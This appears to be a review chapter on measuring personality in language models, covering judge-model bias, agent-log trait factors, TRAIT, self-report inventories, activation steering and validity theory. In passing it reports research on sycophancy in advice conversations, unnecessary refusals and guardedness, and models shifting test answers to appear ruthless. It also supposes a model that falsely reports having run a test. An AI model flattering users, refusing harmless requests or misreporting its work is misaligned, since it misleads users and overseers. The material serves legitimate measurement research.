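Model judges are more dependable when the question is specific. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues used a model to judge whether chatbots showed particular helpful or harmful behaviors in simulated conversations. The majority of expert raters agreed with the model in 83.3 percent of the cases they reviewed, with a kappa of 0.667. These figures imply that they would have agreed in half the cases by chance. A judge this accurate is useful for counting behaviors, but its biases are more likely to affect an overall rating of agreeableness.

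A judge might, for example, prefer the style of models trained like itself. Researchers can check for this by having judges from two companies rate both companies' models. Suppose company A's judge gives A's model 4.3 for agreeableness and B's model 3.9, while B's judge gives them 3.8 and 4.0. Subtracting one judge's gap from the other's gives

(4.3 − 3.9) − (3.8 − 4.0) = 0.6

Any real difference between the two models cancels out, as does each judge's general leniency. The remaining 0.6 points are the two judges' combined preference for their own side.

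This check cannot detect a preference that both judges share, such as mistaking politeness for concern. Adding more judges doesn't remove it either. If *s* is the typical size of the error that all judges share and *u* is the typical size of each judge's individual error, the average of *k* judges has a typical error of

√(s² + u²/k)

With *s* = 0.3 and *u* = 0.4, the typical error is 0.5 points for one judge and 0.33 for a panel of ten. Adding more judges can't reduce it below 0.3, the error they all share. Finding that shared error requires comparing the judges with people or with recorded behavior, and Körner and colleagues' results suggest that human raters also respond to style.

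### Public rankings

Some public leaderboards rate the manner of a model's replies. EQ-Bench scores models from 0 to 10 on qualities that include warmth, assertiveness and how humanlike they seem. It also compares pairs of models on the same prompts and converts the results into an Elo score, a relative rating like those of chess players. On the chess scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

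P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where *R* is a model's rating, so a lead of 100 points means winning 64 percent of comparisons. Such a rating puts models in order without showing how much of a quality any of them has. If every model on the list were very warm, one of them would still come last for warmth.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced AA-PersonalityBench in October 2026 as a separate test from its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in the index, which cover knowledge work, coding, science and general abilities, and none rates personality.

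Rankings can also encourage developers to change a model's style. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which introduces software for measuring the traits models show, cites concerns about an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two replies. That version was wordy and used many emojis. If voters reward this style, a developer can raise a model's ranking without making it more patient or honest.

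### From agent logs to six factors

Zhao and colleagues avoided overall trait ratings by calculating scores from what AI agents had already done. Their method, A-B-D (short for Agent Behavioral-Data), began with 345,667 logs of agents attempting tasks from 21 benchmarks. After removing unsuitable logs and limiting each combination of model, task type and software to 30, they analyzed 27,803 logs from 80 models. They proceeded as follows:

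1. They described each log with 318 features. For 211 of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B labeled each step with the kinds of behavior it contained, such as planning, reasoning or executing. The features record, for example, how often a step with planning follows one with evaluation. The other 107 come from LIWC-22, a program that mostly counts words in categories such as politeness or negation.
2. They removed the effects of the task and of the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. A harness that demands a written plan would otherwise make every model it runs look like a planner.
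3. They kept only features that passed three filters, described below.
4. They ran factor analyses on the remaining features, one for behavior and one for language.

The second step treats the value of a feature in log *i* as

y_i = μ + α_task + β_harness + γ_model + e_i

where μ is a baseline, α and β are the effects of the task type and harness, γ is the model's own contribution and *e* is what remains. Zhao and colleagues estimated all the effects together and subtracted only α and β. They could separate a harness from a model only where several models had used the same harness, so they dropped harnesses that had run just one.

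The filters each exclude a different kind of accidental difference:

- **Stability within a task.** They split a model's logs for one task type into random halves and averaged the feature in each. Across all models and tasks, the correlation *r* between the halves had to give 2r / (1 + r) of at least 0.7, which requires an *r* of about 0.54. The formula corrects for each half containing only half the logs. Of the 318 features, 179 passed.
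- **Consistency across tasks.** Models that show more of a feature in one type of task should also show more of it in others. The average correlation between task types had to be at least 0.3, and 118 features remained.
- **Differences between models.** At least 10 percent of a feature's remaining variance had to lie between models instead of between logs of the same model. This left 79 features, 31 for behavior and 48 for language.

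Three quarters of the features therefore failed to behave like traits. Even those that passed say little about a model in a single log. The most distinctive, how often a model writes "we", had 49 percent of its variance between models, and many had 10 to 25 percent. Averages are much more informative. For a feature with 20 percent, the average of 30 logs has a reliability of

30 × 0.2 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) = 0.88

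The two factor analyses produced six factors, the first two from behavior and the other four from language:

| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini |
| Deliberate | Analyzes what it has just seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
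| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5.1 Codex |
| Responsible | Uses words like "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.6 27B, Qwen3.7 Plus |
| Energetic | Cheerfully narrates its own looking and checking | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | Uses many words like "not", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol, MiniMax M2.1 |

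Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out a different task type each time, to test whether the factors depended on one kind of work. The two behavioral factors hardly changed, with Tucker congruence of at least 0.97 every time. The absolutist factor was the least stable. Its congruence fell to 0.61 without the software engineering tasks, and no matching factor appeared without the dialogue tasks.

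### Weak points in the records

The planful and deliberate factors depend on GPT-OSS-120B's labels, which often differed from a human annotator's (kappa = 0.30 on 56 steps). GPT-OSS-120B labeled planning in 22 steps and reasoning in 18, while the person labeled them in 11 and 8. The filters cannot catch systematic labeling errors. If the labeler counts every "Now I'll open the file" as planning, a model that habitually writes such sentences will look reliably planful across all kinds of tasks.

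Models like o3 and GPT-5.1 may also have low planful scores because OpenAI doesn't release their full reasoning, so the logs would not show plans they made there. This is unlikely to be the whole reason, because OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B scored about as low as o3, and its reasoning is available.

Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice in the results, once with a release date in its name and once without. The two entries are probably the same model, but their absolutist scores are 2.38 and −0.66, about three standard deviations apart. Their other scores differ by 0.3 to 0.7. If they are the same model, small differences between models on these factors mean little, and even a large difference in absolutism could come from the choice of logs.

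The logs also come almost entirely from benchmarks, and 51 percent come from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents complete by typing commands. Zhao and colleagues write that no single source dominates the sample, but they count this benchmark's official and community results as two sources. Leaving out one task type at a time never removed the benchmark completely, because its tasks fall under several types.

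Behavior in command-line work may not show how a model treats someone who asks for personal advice. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people had asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality, according to a company passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. No benchmark of programming tasks would reveal that difference, and outside researchers rarely have access to such conversations. Classifying conversations also requires judgment, so the percentages depend on what the classifier counts as sycophancy.

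### Comparing the factors with self-reports

Zhao and colleagues compared the six factors with the models' own BFI scores and found an average absolute correlation of 0.11. They had matched the planful and deliberate factors to conscientiousness, responsible to agreeableness, and energetic to extraversion in advance. The highest correlation in the expected direction was 0.12, between planful and conscientiousness. The correlation between responsible and agreeableness was −0.20, so models that rated themselves as more agreeable used slightly fewer words like "please", though this was not statistically significant.

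An average of 0.11 is no evidence of even a weak link. Judging from the significance levels they report, Zhao and colleagues compared about 65 models, and with that many, unrelated measures would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.10 by chance. The result for any one pair is imprecise. For extraversion and energetic, the correlation was 0.07, but the data are compatible with anything from about −0.18 to 0.31. Still, all four matched pairs had correlations of 0.12 or lower. That would be unlikely if models' self-reports typically predicted these factors as well as people's self-reports predict matching behavior, where Zhao and colleagues put the correlation at about 0.30.

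### What a trait name adds

These results could mean that the models describe themselves inaccurately, or that the factors do not measure the traits they were matched with. A statistical analysis can show that some features rise and fall together across models, but researchers name each factor afterward, and a name like "responsible" implies much more than the features do.

The word "conscientious" is useful because behaviors such as planning ahead, keeping promises, working carefully and finishing tasks tend to occur together in people, so seeing some of them lets us predict the others. A model might state a plan at every step because its developer trained it to, without being any more likely to check its work or follow an inconvenient instruction. Its planning would consistently distinguish it from other models, but calling the model conscientious would lead users to expect behavior that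 nobody has observed.

Some of Zhao and colleagues' own results show that the factor names fit poorly. Newer models score higher on the planful factor (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) but lower on the deliberate factor (−0.24), although both are supposed to correspond to conscientiousness. Models that score higher on the responsible factor complete fewer tasks successfully (−0.31). That is odd for a measure of responsibility but unsurprising for a count of friendly and polite words, which older and less capable models use more often. Scores on the responsible factor have a correlation of −0.68 with release date.

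The name "Planful" is better supported, because the factor correlates with task success (0.38), as conscientiousness does with performance in people. But this correlation may exist only because newer models are both more planful and more capable. Comparing models of similar age and ability would be a fairer test. An even better test would be whether the factor predicts behavior that isn't already counted in it, such as whether an agent admits a mistake or stays within its permissions.

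The name given to a behavior measure also affects what comparing it with self-reports can show. If writing "please" and "we" is not a good measure of agreeableness, a model can rate itself as highly agreeable, rarely write either word, and still have described itself correctly.

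## Tests built for language models

Zhao and colleagues had to match what they counted in agents' logs with human traits that might not fit. A test written for language models can avoid this problem by using situations chatbots encounter, or by measuring habits people don't have, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) built TRAIT, which keeps human traits but replaces self-ratings with requests for advice. Contreras kept self-ratings but wrote new items about chatbot behavior. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two ways of handling a situation, and looked for directions inside the models that would change the choice.

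| Test | Source of the traits | What the model does | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIT | Big Five and Dark Triad | Chooses among four pieces of advice | Trait level requested in a prompt |
| Chatbot-behavior inventory | Factor analysis of models' own answers | Rates statements about itself | Ratings of the models' replies |
| Two-option scenarios | Parts of five human inventories | Chooses between two courses of action | Questionnaires on the same traits |

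### TRAIT

Lee and colleagues started with the 44 items of the BFI and the 27 items of the Short Dark Triad, and expanded them in four steps:

1. GPT-4 turned the 71 items into 1,600 more specific descriptions. An item about being outgoing and sociable became, for example, a preference for sociable hobbies over solitary ones.
2. For each description, the researchers drew 20 everyday situations at random from a database of 6.45 million entries, and GPT-4 picked the five most relevant.
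3. GPT-4 wrote a user's question about each situation. In one, someone who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walks less peaceful, and asks what to do.
4. Each of the 8,000 questions received four possible answers. Two suit a person high on the trait, such as inviting a friend to a mindfulness class, and two suit a person low on it, such as walking alone.

To score a model, researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to the four answer letters. They do this twice, swapping the high-trait and low-trait answers, and average the results. A preference for the letter A therefore helps both kinds of answer equally. The trait score is the percentage of questions on which the model prefers a high-trait answer.

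The next table compares TRAIT with ordinary inventories and with a yes-or-no test that a language model wrote. The figures are percentages averaged over eight models, mostly small open ones from 2023 and 2024. Lower is better except in the last column, which shows how often a score moved in the requested direction after the model was prompted to show a high or low level of the trait.

| Test | Refused | Changed with prompt | Changed with option order | Changed with paraphrase | Moved as instructed |
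|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI | 53.9 | 37.2 | 62.0 | 22.9 | 45.0 |
| IPIP-NEO | 49.5 | 44.5 | 62.3 | 24.5 | 40.0 |
| Yes-or-no test, Big Five | 41.7 | 27.2 | 36.7 | 27.1 | 62.5 |
| TRAIT, Big Five | 3.1 | 31.6 | 33.5 | 24.5 | 77.5 |
| Short Dark Triad | 45.7 | 54.7 | 66.5 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| TRAIT, Dark Triad | 3.3 | 28.1 | 28.2 | 16.8 | 83.3 |

The drop in refusals is the clearest improvement, but it matters less now because the 25 newer models that Contreras tested refused fewer than 0.1 percent of self-report items.

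TRAIT's gain in reliability is smaller than the comparison with the BFI suggests. On the Big Five, TRAIT was hardly more consistent than the yes-or-no test. Each TRAIT answer counts as either high or low, so swapping the order of the options would change 50 percent of random answers. It changed 33.5 percent of the actual answers. Averaging the scores from the two orders removes this effect from the final score, but many of the underlying preferences must be weak.

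Some models' scores also depended on the instructions. Under three prompts, GPT-4's psychopathy score stayed between 0.1 and 0.5, while GPT-3.5's ranged from 0.2 to 28.5 and a small OLMo model's from 21 to 74. When Popa and colleagues used TRAIT to study faking, they tried only one wording for each implied situation, reasoning that TRAIT is not very sensitive to wording. That assumption is reasonable for GPT-4 but not for every model.

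The last column shows that models follow instructions, so it has the same limit as evidence of validity as other experiments with assigned characters. Lee and colleagues also had two psychology professionals guess whether an answer was meant to be high or low on its trait, and the professionals were right for 97.5 percent of a sample of 200 items. This suggests that the answers are keyed correctly, but also that it is easy to tell which ones are meant to score high, which helps explain why models could change their scores so much when Popa and colleagues told them to look ruthless. Neither check compares TRAIT scores with a model's behavior outside the test.

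The scores partly match the flattering profile. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus chose the agreeable answer about 86 percent of the time, the conscientious answer more than 90 percent of the time, and the psychopathic answer almost never. But they chose the extraverted answer only 35 and 27 percent of the time, respectively. Post-trained models also scored lower on openness than base models (56 against 68), whereas Han and colleagues found that post-training raised openness on the BFI. The two studies used different models, so the contrast is only weak evidence that rating oneself as open and recommending something new are separate tendencies.

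The models' advice on a single theme varied a great deal with the situation. For 52 percent of the agreeableness descriptions, models gave two or three high-trait answers out of five. Coin tosses would produce such a split 62.5 percent of the time. A TRAIT score can be a precise average over 1,000 situations but a poor predictor of a model's answer in any one of them.

### Items about disclaimers and refusals

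Contreras began with 12 kinds of behavior that researchers already knew to differ among chatbots, including flattery, unnecessary refusals, hedging and unrequested detail. The test has 20 statements to rate from 1 to 5 and five short scenarios for each behavior, or 300 items in total. The statements describe habits rather than feelings, and avoid words like "always", which tend to draw the same answer from every model. A typical statement is about giving more background than the user requested. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time.

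A factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five factors, and Contreras kept the 100 statements that clearly belonged to one of them. The last column of the table comes from the published scoring key.

| Factor | Items | Contreras's description of a high scorer | Effect of agreeing with any item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | Adapts to the user, structures replies, engages | Lowers the score |
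| Deference | 26 | Stays within the request, withholds judgment | Lowers the score |
| Guardedness | 16 | Cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | Raises the score |
| Boldness | 10 | Original, confident, opinionated | Raises the score |
| Verbosity | 19 | Adds disclaimers, introductions and offers of help | Raises the score |

Contreras ran the analysis on the first 15 answers to each item and again on the last 15, and the factors matched closely, with Tucker congruence of at least 0.957 for each. Both halves came from the same 25 models, so this shows that the models answer consistently, not that other models would produce the same factors. Leaving out one developer at a time tests that better. Most factors still replicated, but verbosity's congruence fell to 0.61 without OpenAI's four models. The five-factor model also fitted the second half of the data poorly, with a comparative fit index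 of 0.53, while the preregistered plan required more than 0.90.

A more serious problem is that, in the scoring key, every item within a final factor counts in the same direction. About half of the original statements were reverse-keyed, but only with respect to the 12 starting categories. Contreras acknowledges that agreement bias may have inflated the scales' consistency, but describes only boldness and verbosity as one-directional.

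Some of the groupings look like response bias. A model's responsiveness score rises if it disagrees that it treats instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification, but also if it disagrees that it follows instructions exactly as stated. Its boldness score rises if it agrees that it speaks plainly without qualification, but also if it agrees that it adds reminders even to simple factual answers. A general habit of agreeing or disagreeing would explain these groupings more easily than a trait would.

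Such a habit would also make responsiveness and deference correlate positively with each other and negatively with the other three factors. The three largest correlations fit this pattern: 0.43 between responsiveness and deference, −0.63 between responsiveness and boldness, and −0.64 between deference and guardedness. The other seven were no larger than 0.28 in either direction, so one bias cannot account for all five factors. But the scales' high alphas are not good evidence that they measure traits.

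### Self-reports, people and judge models

Contreras then tested whether these self-reports matched behavior. The 25 models answered 20 ordinary requests five times each, giving 2,500 replies. In one request, a user plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes and asks for thoughts. In another, a user asks about the difference between a crocodile and an alligator. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated the replies from other companies' models on all five factors, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies. The table shows how closely the self-reports, the model ratings and the human ratings agreed.

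| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judge models largely agreed about how the models behaved, so the replies contained visible differences, but the models' self-reports hardly reflected them. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself two standard deviations less guarded than average, and people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

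Unreliable ratings explain only part of this. Contreras calculated from the consistency of the human ratings that the highest correlation a perfect self-report could reach was between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the factor. Guardedness had the lowest correlation even though its maximum possible correlation was the highest. Its correlation was 0.35 on the four requests designed to elicit caution, but that figure is based on only a few ratings per model.

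Verbosity is a partial exception, since 0.40 is about 71 percent of the highest value possible with these data. With 25 models, though, the true value could be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity had almost no relation to the number of words a model wrote (0.12) and a somewhat stronger relation to how often the model offered further help (0.35).

Most earlier comparisons of models' self-reports with their behavior used human inventories. The weak agreement they found could mean that models describe themselves inaccurately, or that words like "agreeable" don't capture how models differ. Contreras replaced the human traits but kept the same rating format, and found that the gap between self-report and behavior remained, so human trait words can't be the whole explanation.

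The new scales could still be at fault, because some of them do not match their names. For example, a model scores higher on deference if it disagrees that it uses encouraging language, but the human raters judged whether its replies deferred to the user. The guardedness scale matches its name better, since it includes items such as preferring to refuse a harmless request over fulfilling a harmful one. Its failure is therefore stronger evidence against self-report. The question format may also matter. Contreras ranked the models by their answers to the 60 scenario items, and this ranking was unrelated to the one from the rated statements (correlation −0.07).

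An average of 0.09 is far below the agreement between people's self-ratings and their friends' ratings, but Contreras's raters saw only a few replies. The average is not much lower than the weak link between people's trait scores and their specific behaviors.

On responsiveness, self-reports had a correlation of 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A researcher who used only judge models might have concluded that the self-reports were valid. Judges and tested models may encode similar notions of how a helpful assistant sounds, and adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not remove their agreement. The statistical evidence is weak, though. The difference between the correlations had a p-value of 0.042, with no correction for testing five factors. If there were no real differences, five independent tests would still produce at least one p-value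 below 0.05 about 23 percent of the time. Contreras calls the result suggestive.

### Choices between two courses of action

Liu and colleagues argue against applying human trait models to AI, but they took their 20 behavioral patterns from human inventories of conscientiousness, risk-taking, compliance, honesty-humility and impulsivity. The new part is that the model answers by choosing what to do in a scenario. In one of the 3,200 scenarios, six bags of groceries are lying around a kitchen, and the model can either leave the food in the bags and find things as needed or sort it and put it away.

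Each pattern appears in four settings: the model's stated choices for itself, its advice to a user about daily life, its advice on a task, and its work on a task. Profiles from random halves of the scenarios in one setting had an average correlation of 0.93. The average between settings was 0.76, and the correlation between the model's choices for itself and its work on tasks was only 0.63.

The layout of the options makes these figures hard to trust. Option A is always the looser or riskier choice, and option B is always the more controlled one. Choosing B raises the score on the seven patterns for conscientiousness and honesty-humility and lowers it on the other 13. A model that always answered B would therefore have a distinctive profile and a correlation of 1 between the two halves. Before steering, the seven models that Liu and colleagues used chose B in nearly 79 percent of cases, which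 could reflect either caution or a bias toward the letter B. The test lacks what Meyer and colleagues call response orthogonality.

Models' choices differed from their questionnaire scores by an average of 22.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The size of this gap means little because the two scales don't correspond, as with STAR's comparison of impulsive advice and self-ratings. Liu and colleagues also tried to make both options equally respectable, but this is hardly possible for the fairness scenarios, where one option is to take an unfair advantage that nobody is likely to notice.

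The steering experiment is more convincing. For each pattern, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 further situations, each with a pair of contrasting responses. They ran both responses through a model and averaged the difference between its activations:

v = (1/40) Σ [h(loose_i) − h(orderly_i)]

Here *h* is the model's average activation at one layer while it processes a response. They scale the result to a length of 1 and call it a behavioral mode axis. As in Zhang and colleagues' steering experiment, they add a multiple of this direction to the activations, positive for looser behavior and negative for more orderly behavior. Across seven open models and all 20 patterns, steering in one direction raised the share of A answers from 21 to 83 percent, and steering in the other lowered it to 10 percent. Almost all answers remained usable. The situations used to find the axes had no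 lettered options, so a preference for a letter is unlikely to explain this effect. Axes found in situations about the model's own conduct also worked when the model gave advice or did tasks.

Liu and colleagues built two versions of each axis, one from text giving the reasons for a choice and one from text describing the action. Both versions made a small Llama model leave the groceries in their bags. With the axis built from reasons, the model wrote that this felt more spontaneous and flexible, while with the one built from actions, it wrote that it was not in the mood to unpack. A test that counts only the choice would give both versions the same score for organization, even though the first explanation sounds flexible and the second lazy.

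### Designing a better test

The two-option scenarios could easily adopt TRAIT's answer swapping by exchanging A and B in half of the questions. Rating scales are harder to protect, because choosing items by how well they group together can undo the original balance between statements where agreeing raises a trait score and statements where it lowers it. Contreras's original pool of 240 statements was roughly balanced, so each model's average raw answer across the pool could estimate its tendency to agree. Subtracting that average before the factor analysis, and then requiring both kinds of statement in every scale, would show which of the five factors remain.

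A better scale would still need a behavioral criterion from outside the test, and a reliable one takes a lot of data. If *n* ratings per model have a reliability of *r*, reaching a reliability of *R* takes about

n × R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

ratings. People's verbosity ratings had a reliability of 0.31 with a median of 37 ratings per model. Raising it to 0.80 would take about 330 per model, or more than 8,000 for 25 models, compared with the 906 that Contreras collected. The number of models matters as well. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50.

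The criterion should also come from what a model writes or does freely. Even when models carried out a task, Liu and colleagues scored them on the option they named at the start, so a model could choose the orderly method and then work carelessly without affecting its score. STAR avoids lettered options by classifying advice that models give in their own words, and the A-B-D factors come from records of completed work. Because choices changed so much between settings, a test for coding agents would need a criterion drawn from coding, and a test for advice chatbots would need one drawn from responses to real requests for advice.

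## Whether personality is a meaningful concept for a model

When a chatbot rates the statement "I enjoy parties" at 4 out of 5, it is unclear what the 4 describes, because the chatbot has never been to a party. The rating might describe the kind of text the model writes, a character the model is playing, the model's behavior in one context, or nothing. Researchers have defended each of these answers, starting from different ideas of what makes a psychological test valid.

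### Two accounts of validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Such an attribute gets its meaning from a network of expected relations with things researchers can observe, not from any single observation.

Their example is a test that might measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation could also mean that the test measures academic ambition. But the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are and at 0.68 with another anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety, not ambition, would produce this pattern.

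Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) set a different condition in *The Concept of Validity*. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They want researchers to study how the attribute produces the answers rather than how the scores relate to other attributes.

A model could meet the first standard and fail the second. Researchers could have a model play 500 characters, some anxious and some calm, and find that the anxious characters score higher on the test and on a second anxiety scale, write in a way that readers rate as tense, and make more mistakes after a threat of failure. These results would match most of Cronbach and Meehl's network, apart from the sweating. But the scores would differ because the characters' descriptions differ and the model has learned from text how anxious people talk and act, so the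 model itself need not be more anxious in one run than in another.

A defender of the network account could reply that human anxiety involves the body, so a complete network would include sweating and therefore exclude the model.

The causal account does not automatically rule out personality in models. Psychologists cannot increase a person's extraversion and see how their test answers change, but steering experiments do something similar in a model by changing an internal feature. These experiments provide evidence closer to what Borsboom and colleagues want than any correlation between questionnaires, but they do not show that the feature should be named after a human trait.

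### Personality as a description of text

Serapio-García and colleagues treat personality as something that shows in a model's output. The 4 on the party item would then mean that the model tends to write like people who enjoy parties, whether or not it enjoys anything. Some psychologists treat human traits similarly, and philosophers have a similar theory of the mind. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe it as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them to it predicts its behavior well enough.

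Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, asks what readers recognize when they call a reply typical of Claude. They might be noticing stock phrases or a public stereotype of how Claude talks. Or they might be recognizing broader tendencies, such as what Claude treats as important in a question and how it handles disagreement. Loi compares these tendencies to the style of the guitarist David Gilmour, which experienced listeners can recognize in a solo they have never heard before.

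Only the broader set of tendencies would count as a character, because only it would support predictions about new tasks. Loi suggests testing for it by removing the model's name and familiar phrases, then having people rate how Claude-like unfamiliar replies are, but has not run this test.

The main difficulty for the descriptive view is that questionnaire scores predict models' choices poorly, so calling a model agreeable based on a questionnaire may describe little more than its answers.

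### Tests that presuppose a person

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare giving a model a personality test with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. If the monitor showed 0, nobody would conclude that the robot was dead.

They argue that two things can go wrong when a test moves from people to models. First, psychologists calibrate an inventory on a particular group, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and its items may relate to each other differently in another population. Second, human traits summarize the behavior of beings with bodies and social lives, and some of them, perhaps including anxiety and trust, may mean nothing for a model. The party item is informative about people because those who agree with it tend to be sociable in other ways. If that link is missing in models,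 a model's answer of 4 doesn't indicate how sociable it is in other ways.

Speed ran into this problem when choosing tests for GPT-3.5 in 2023, and dropped a sensation-seeking inventory because it focused on bodily risks and an empathy questionnaire because it asked about dealing with groups and other people. Removing such tests does not solve the whole problem. Lin (2025) points out in *From Prompts to Constructs* that even "I worry about the future" presupposes an experience of time, a lasting self and a body that threats can harm. A person can also answer the party item by remembering parties.

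Sühr and colleagues also object that in many studies, no result could have counted against the idea that models have personalities. In one human sample, average Big Five scores ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so a model that always picks the middle option will look roughly human. If a model's scores differ from people's, researchers can say it has a different personality.

A weakness of the heart monitor comparison is that we already know a robot has no pulse, whereas whether a model has traits is in dispute. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that models lack personality. When a test works differently in models and people, the result alone does not show whether the test is flawed or the trait works differently.

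New tests may not be enough either. Contreras wrote items about chatbot behavior and still found that models' self-reports hardly matched what they did. A new test also has to be calibrated on a population, and Sühr and colleagues say it is unclear what population to use for models. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were versions of the same few.

### How much evidence a claim needs

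Lin's review, written for the *Annual Review of Psychology*, proposes a "dual-validity" framework that combines two questions. One comes from psychological testing and asks what a score means. The other comes from experimental research and asks whether a study can show that one thing caused another. The evidence required grows with the ambition of the claim, as these invented examples show:

| Use of the model | Example | Evidence required |
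|---|---|---|
| Research tool | It sorts diary entries by how much the writers enjoy parties | Accuracy, and stable results when the prompt changes |
| Description of the model | It is sociable | Evidence that the score reflects sociability, and controls for the test conditions |
| Simulation of people | It answers the party item as students would | All of that, plus a match with human data that survives changes of prompt and task |
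| Model of the human mind | It shows why some people enjoy parties | All of that, plus evidence that its internal processes tell us about human ones |

The two questions are hard to separate when the same answer is both a measurement and the result of an experiment. Lin describes a study in which researchers raised a product's price from $5 to $8 in the prompt. The model responded as if competitors' prices and past prices had changed too, and its simulated demand at first rose with the price. Similarly, telling a model that it is in a bar may also change the kind of person it answers as, so a higher score on the party item would not isolate the effect of the bar.

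Lin, citing Löhn and colleagues (2024), notes that the controlled settings that give the most repeatable answers may be the least like ordinary use.

Lin recommends looking for "computational analogs" of human traits, which would play the same role in a theory without assuming human mechanisms. An analog of conscientiousness might be well-organized replies whose format continues to suit the goal. This definition avoids attributing self-discipline to software, but a model could format every reply neatly and still falsely report that it had run a test.

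### Traits of a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a chatbot is best understood as playing a part. Its prompt introduces a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text with what such a character would plausibly say. Many characters fit the conversation so far, and the model does not choose one in advance. Each new line rules some of them out.

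Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the chatbot regenerates that last reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it never had one object in mind. Similarly, a 4 on the party item may come from one of several characters that fit the prompt, and another run could produce a less sociable one. Any love of parties would belong to the character, as it would in a novel. They conclude that there is no "true authentic voice" of the underlying model for a test to uncover.

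Their paper is explicitly about base models, however. Beckmann and Butlin argue that post-training gives one character, the helpful assistant, a special status. They cite work by Lu and colleagues, who had three open models play 275 roles and averaged each model's activations for each role. In all three models, these averages varied most along an axis from assistant-like roles, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon. When a user kept asking one model, Qwen 3 32B, about its experience, its activations moved away from the assistant end and its responses began to include claims that it was conscious. Holding the activations near the assistant end prevented this.

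Beckmann and Butlin then tested how such a character persists. They took a conversation in which Qwen had already drifted and edited only the stored activations from its own earlier turns, leaving the text unchanged. They asked "who are you?" ten times with and without the edit. Every answer described the model as a "ghost in the machine" without the edit and as a language model with it. The character was therefore partly an internal state that affected later answers, which is the kind of cause Borsboom and colleagues require.

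Whether characters have clear boundaries is less certain. Four dimensions accounted for 70 percent of the variation between roles in Gemma 2, but it took 19 in Llama 3.3. Even in a model with few dimensions, one character could blend gradually into another. Beckmann and Butlin describe this evidence as promising but limited.

They also distinguish deep personas from shallow roles. An assistant playing the villain Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model in which researchers have induced the character more deeply does not. This could explain why persona prompts change questionnaire answers more than choices. The prompt may change only the role, while the assistant's dispositions still govern what the model does. If so, we would have to remove the persona prompt to learn how the assistant, rather than the role, answers the party item.

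### Traits that vary with context

Wang and colleagues concluded that a model's traits depend on its inputs, and they propose a "distributed personality" framework. Under this framework, a model might rate the party item at 4 in a chat about the weekend and at 2 while debugging code, and both answers would be part of its personality.

One way to make this precise is to let s(c) be the model's score in context *c* and p(c) the share of its use that takes place there. Its average score is then

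S = Σ p(c) s(c)

Suppose model A scores 4.5 on extraversion in casual chats and 2.5 in coding sessions, while model B scores 3 in both. If 90 percent of use is coding, A averages 2.7 and seems less extraverted than B. If 60 percent is casual chat, A averages 3.7 and seems more extraverted. Each ranking is correct for its mix of contexts and incomplete unless that mix is reported.

The framework could fit any result, because researchers can always attribute an inconsistent answer to a new context. To be testable, the framework has to predict which contexts will raise or lower a score before anyone runs the test.

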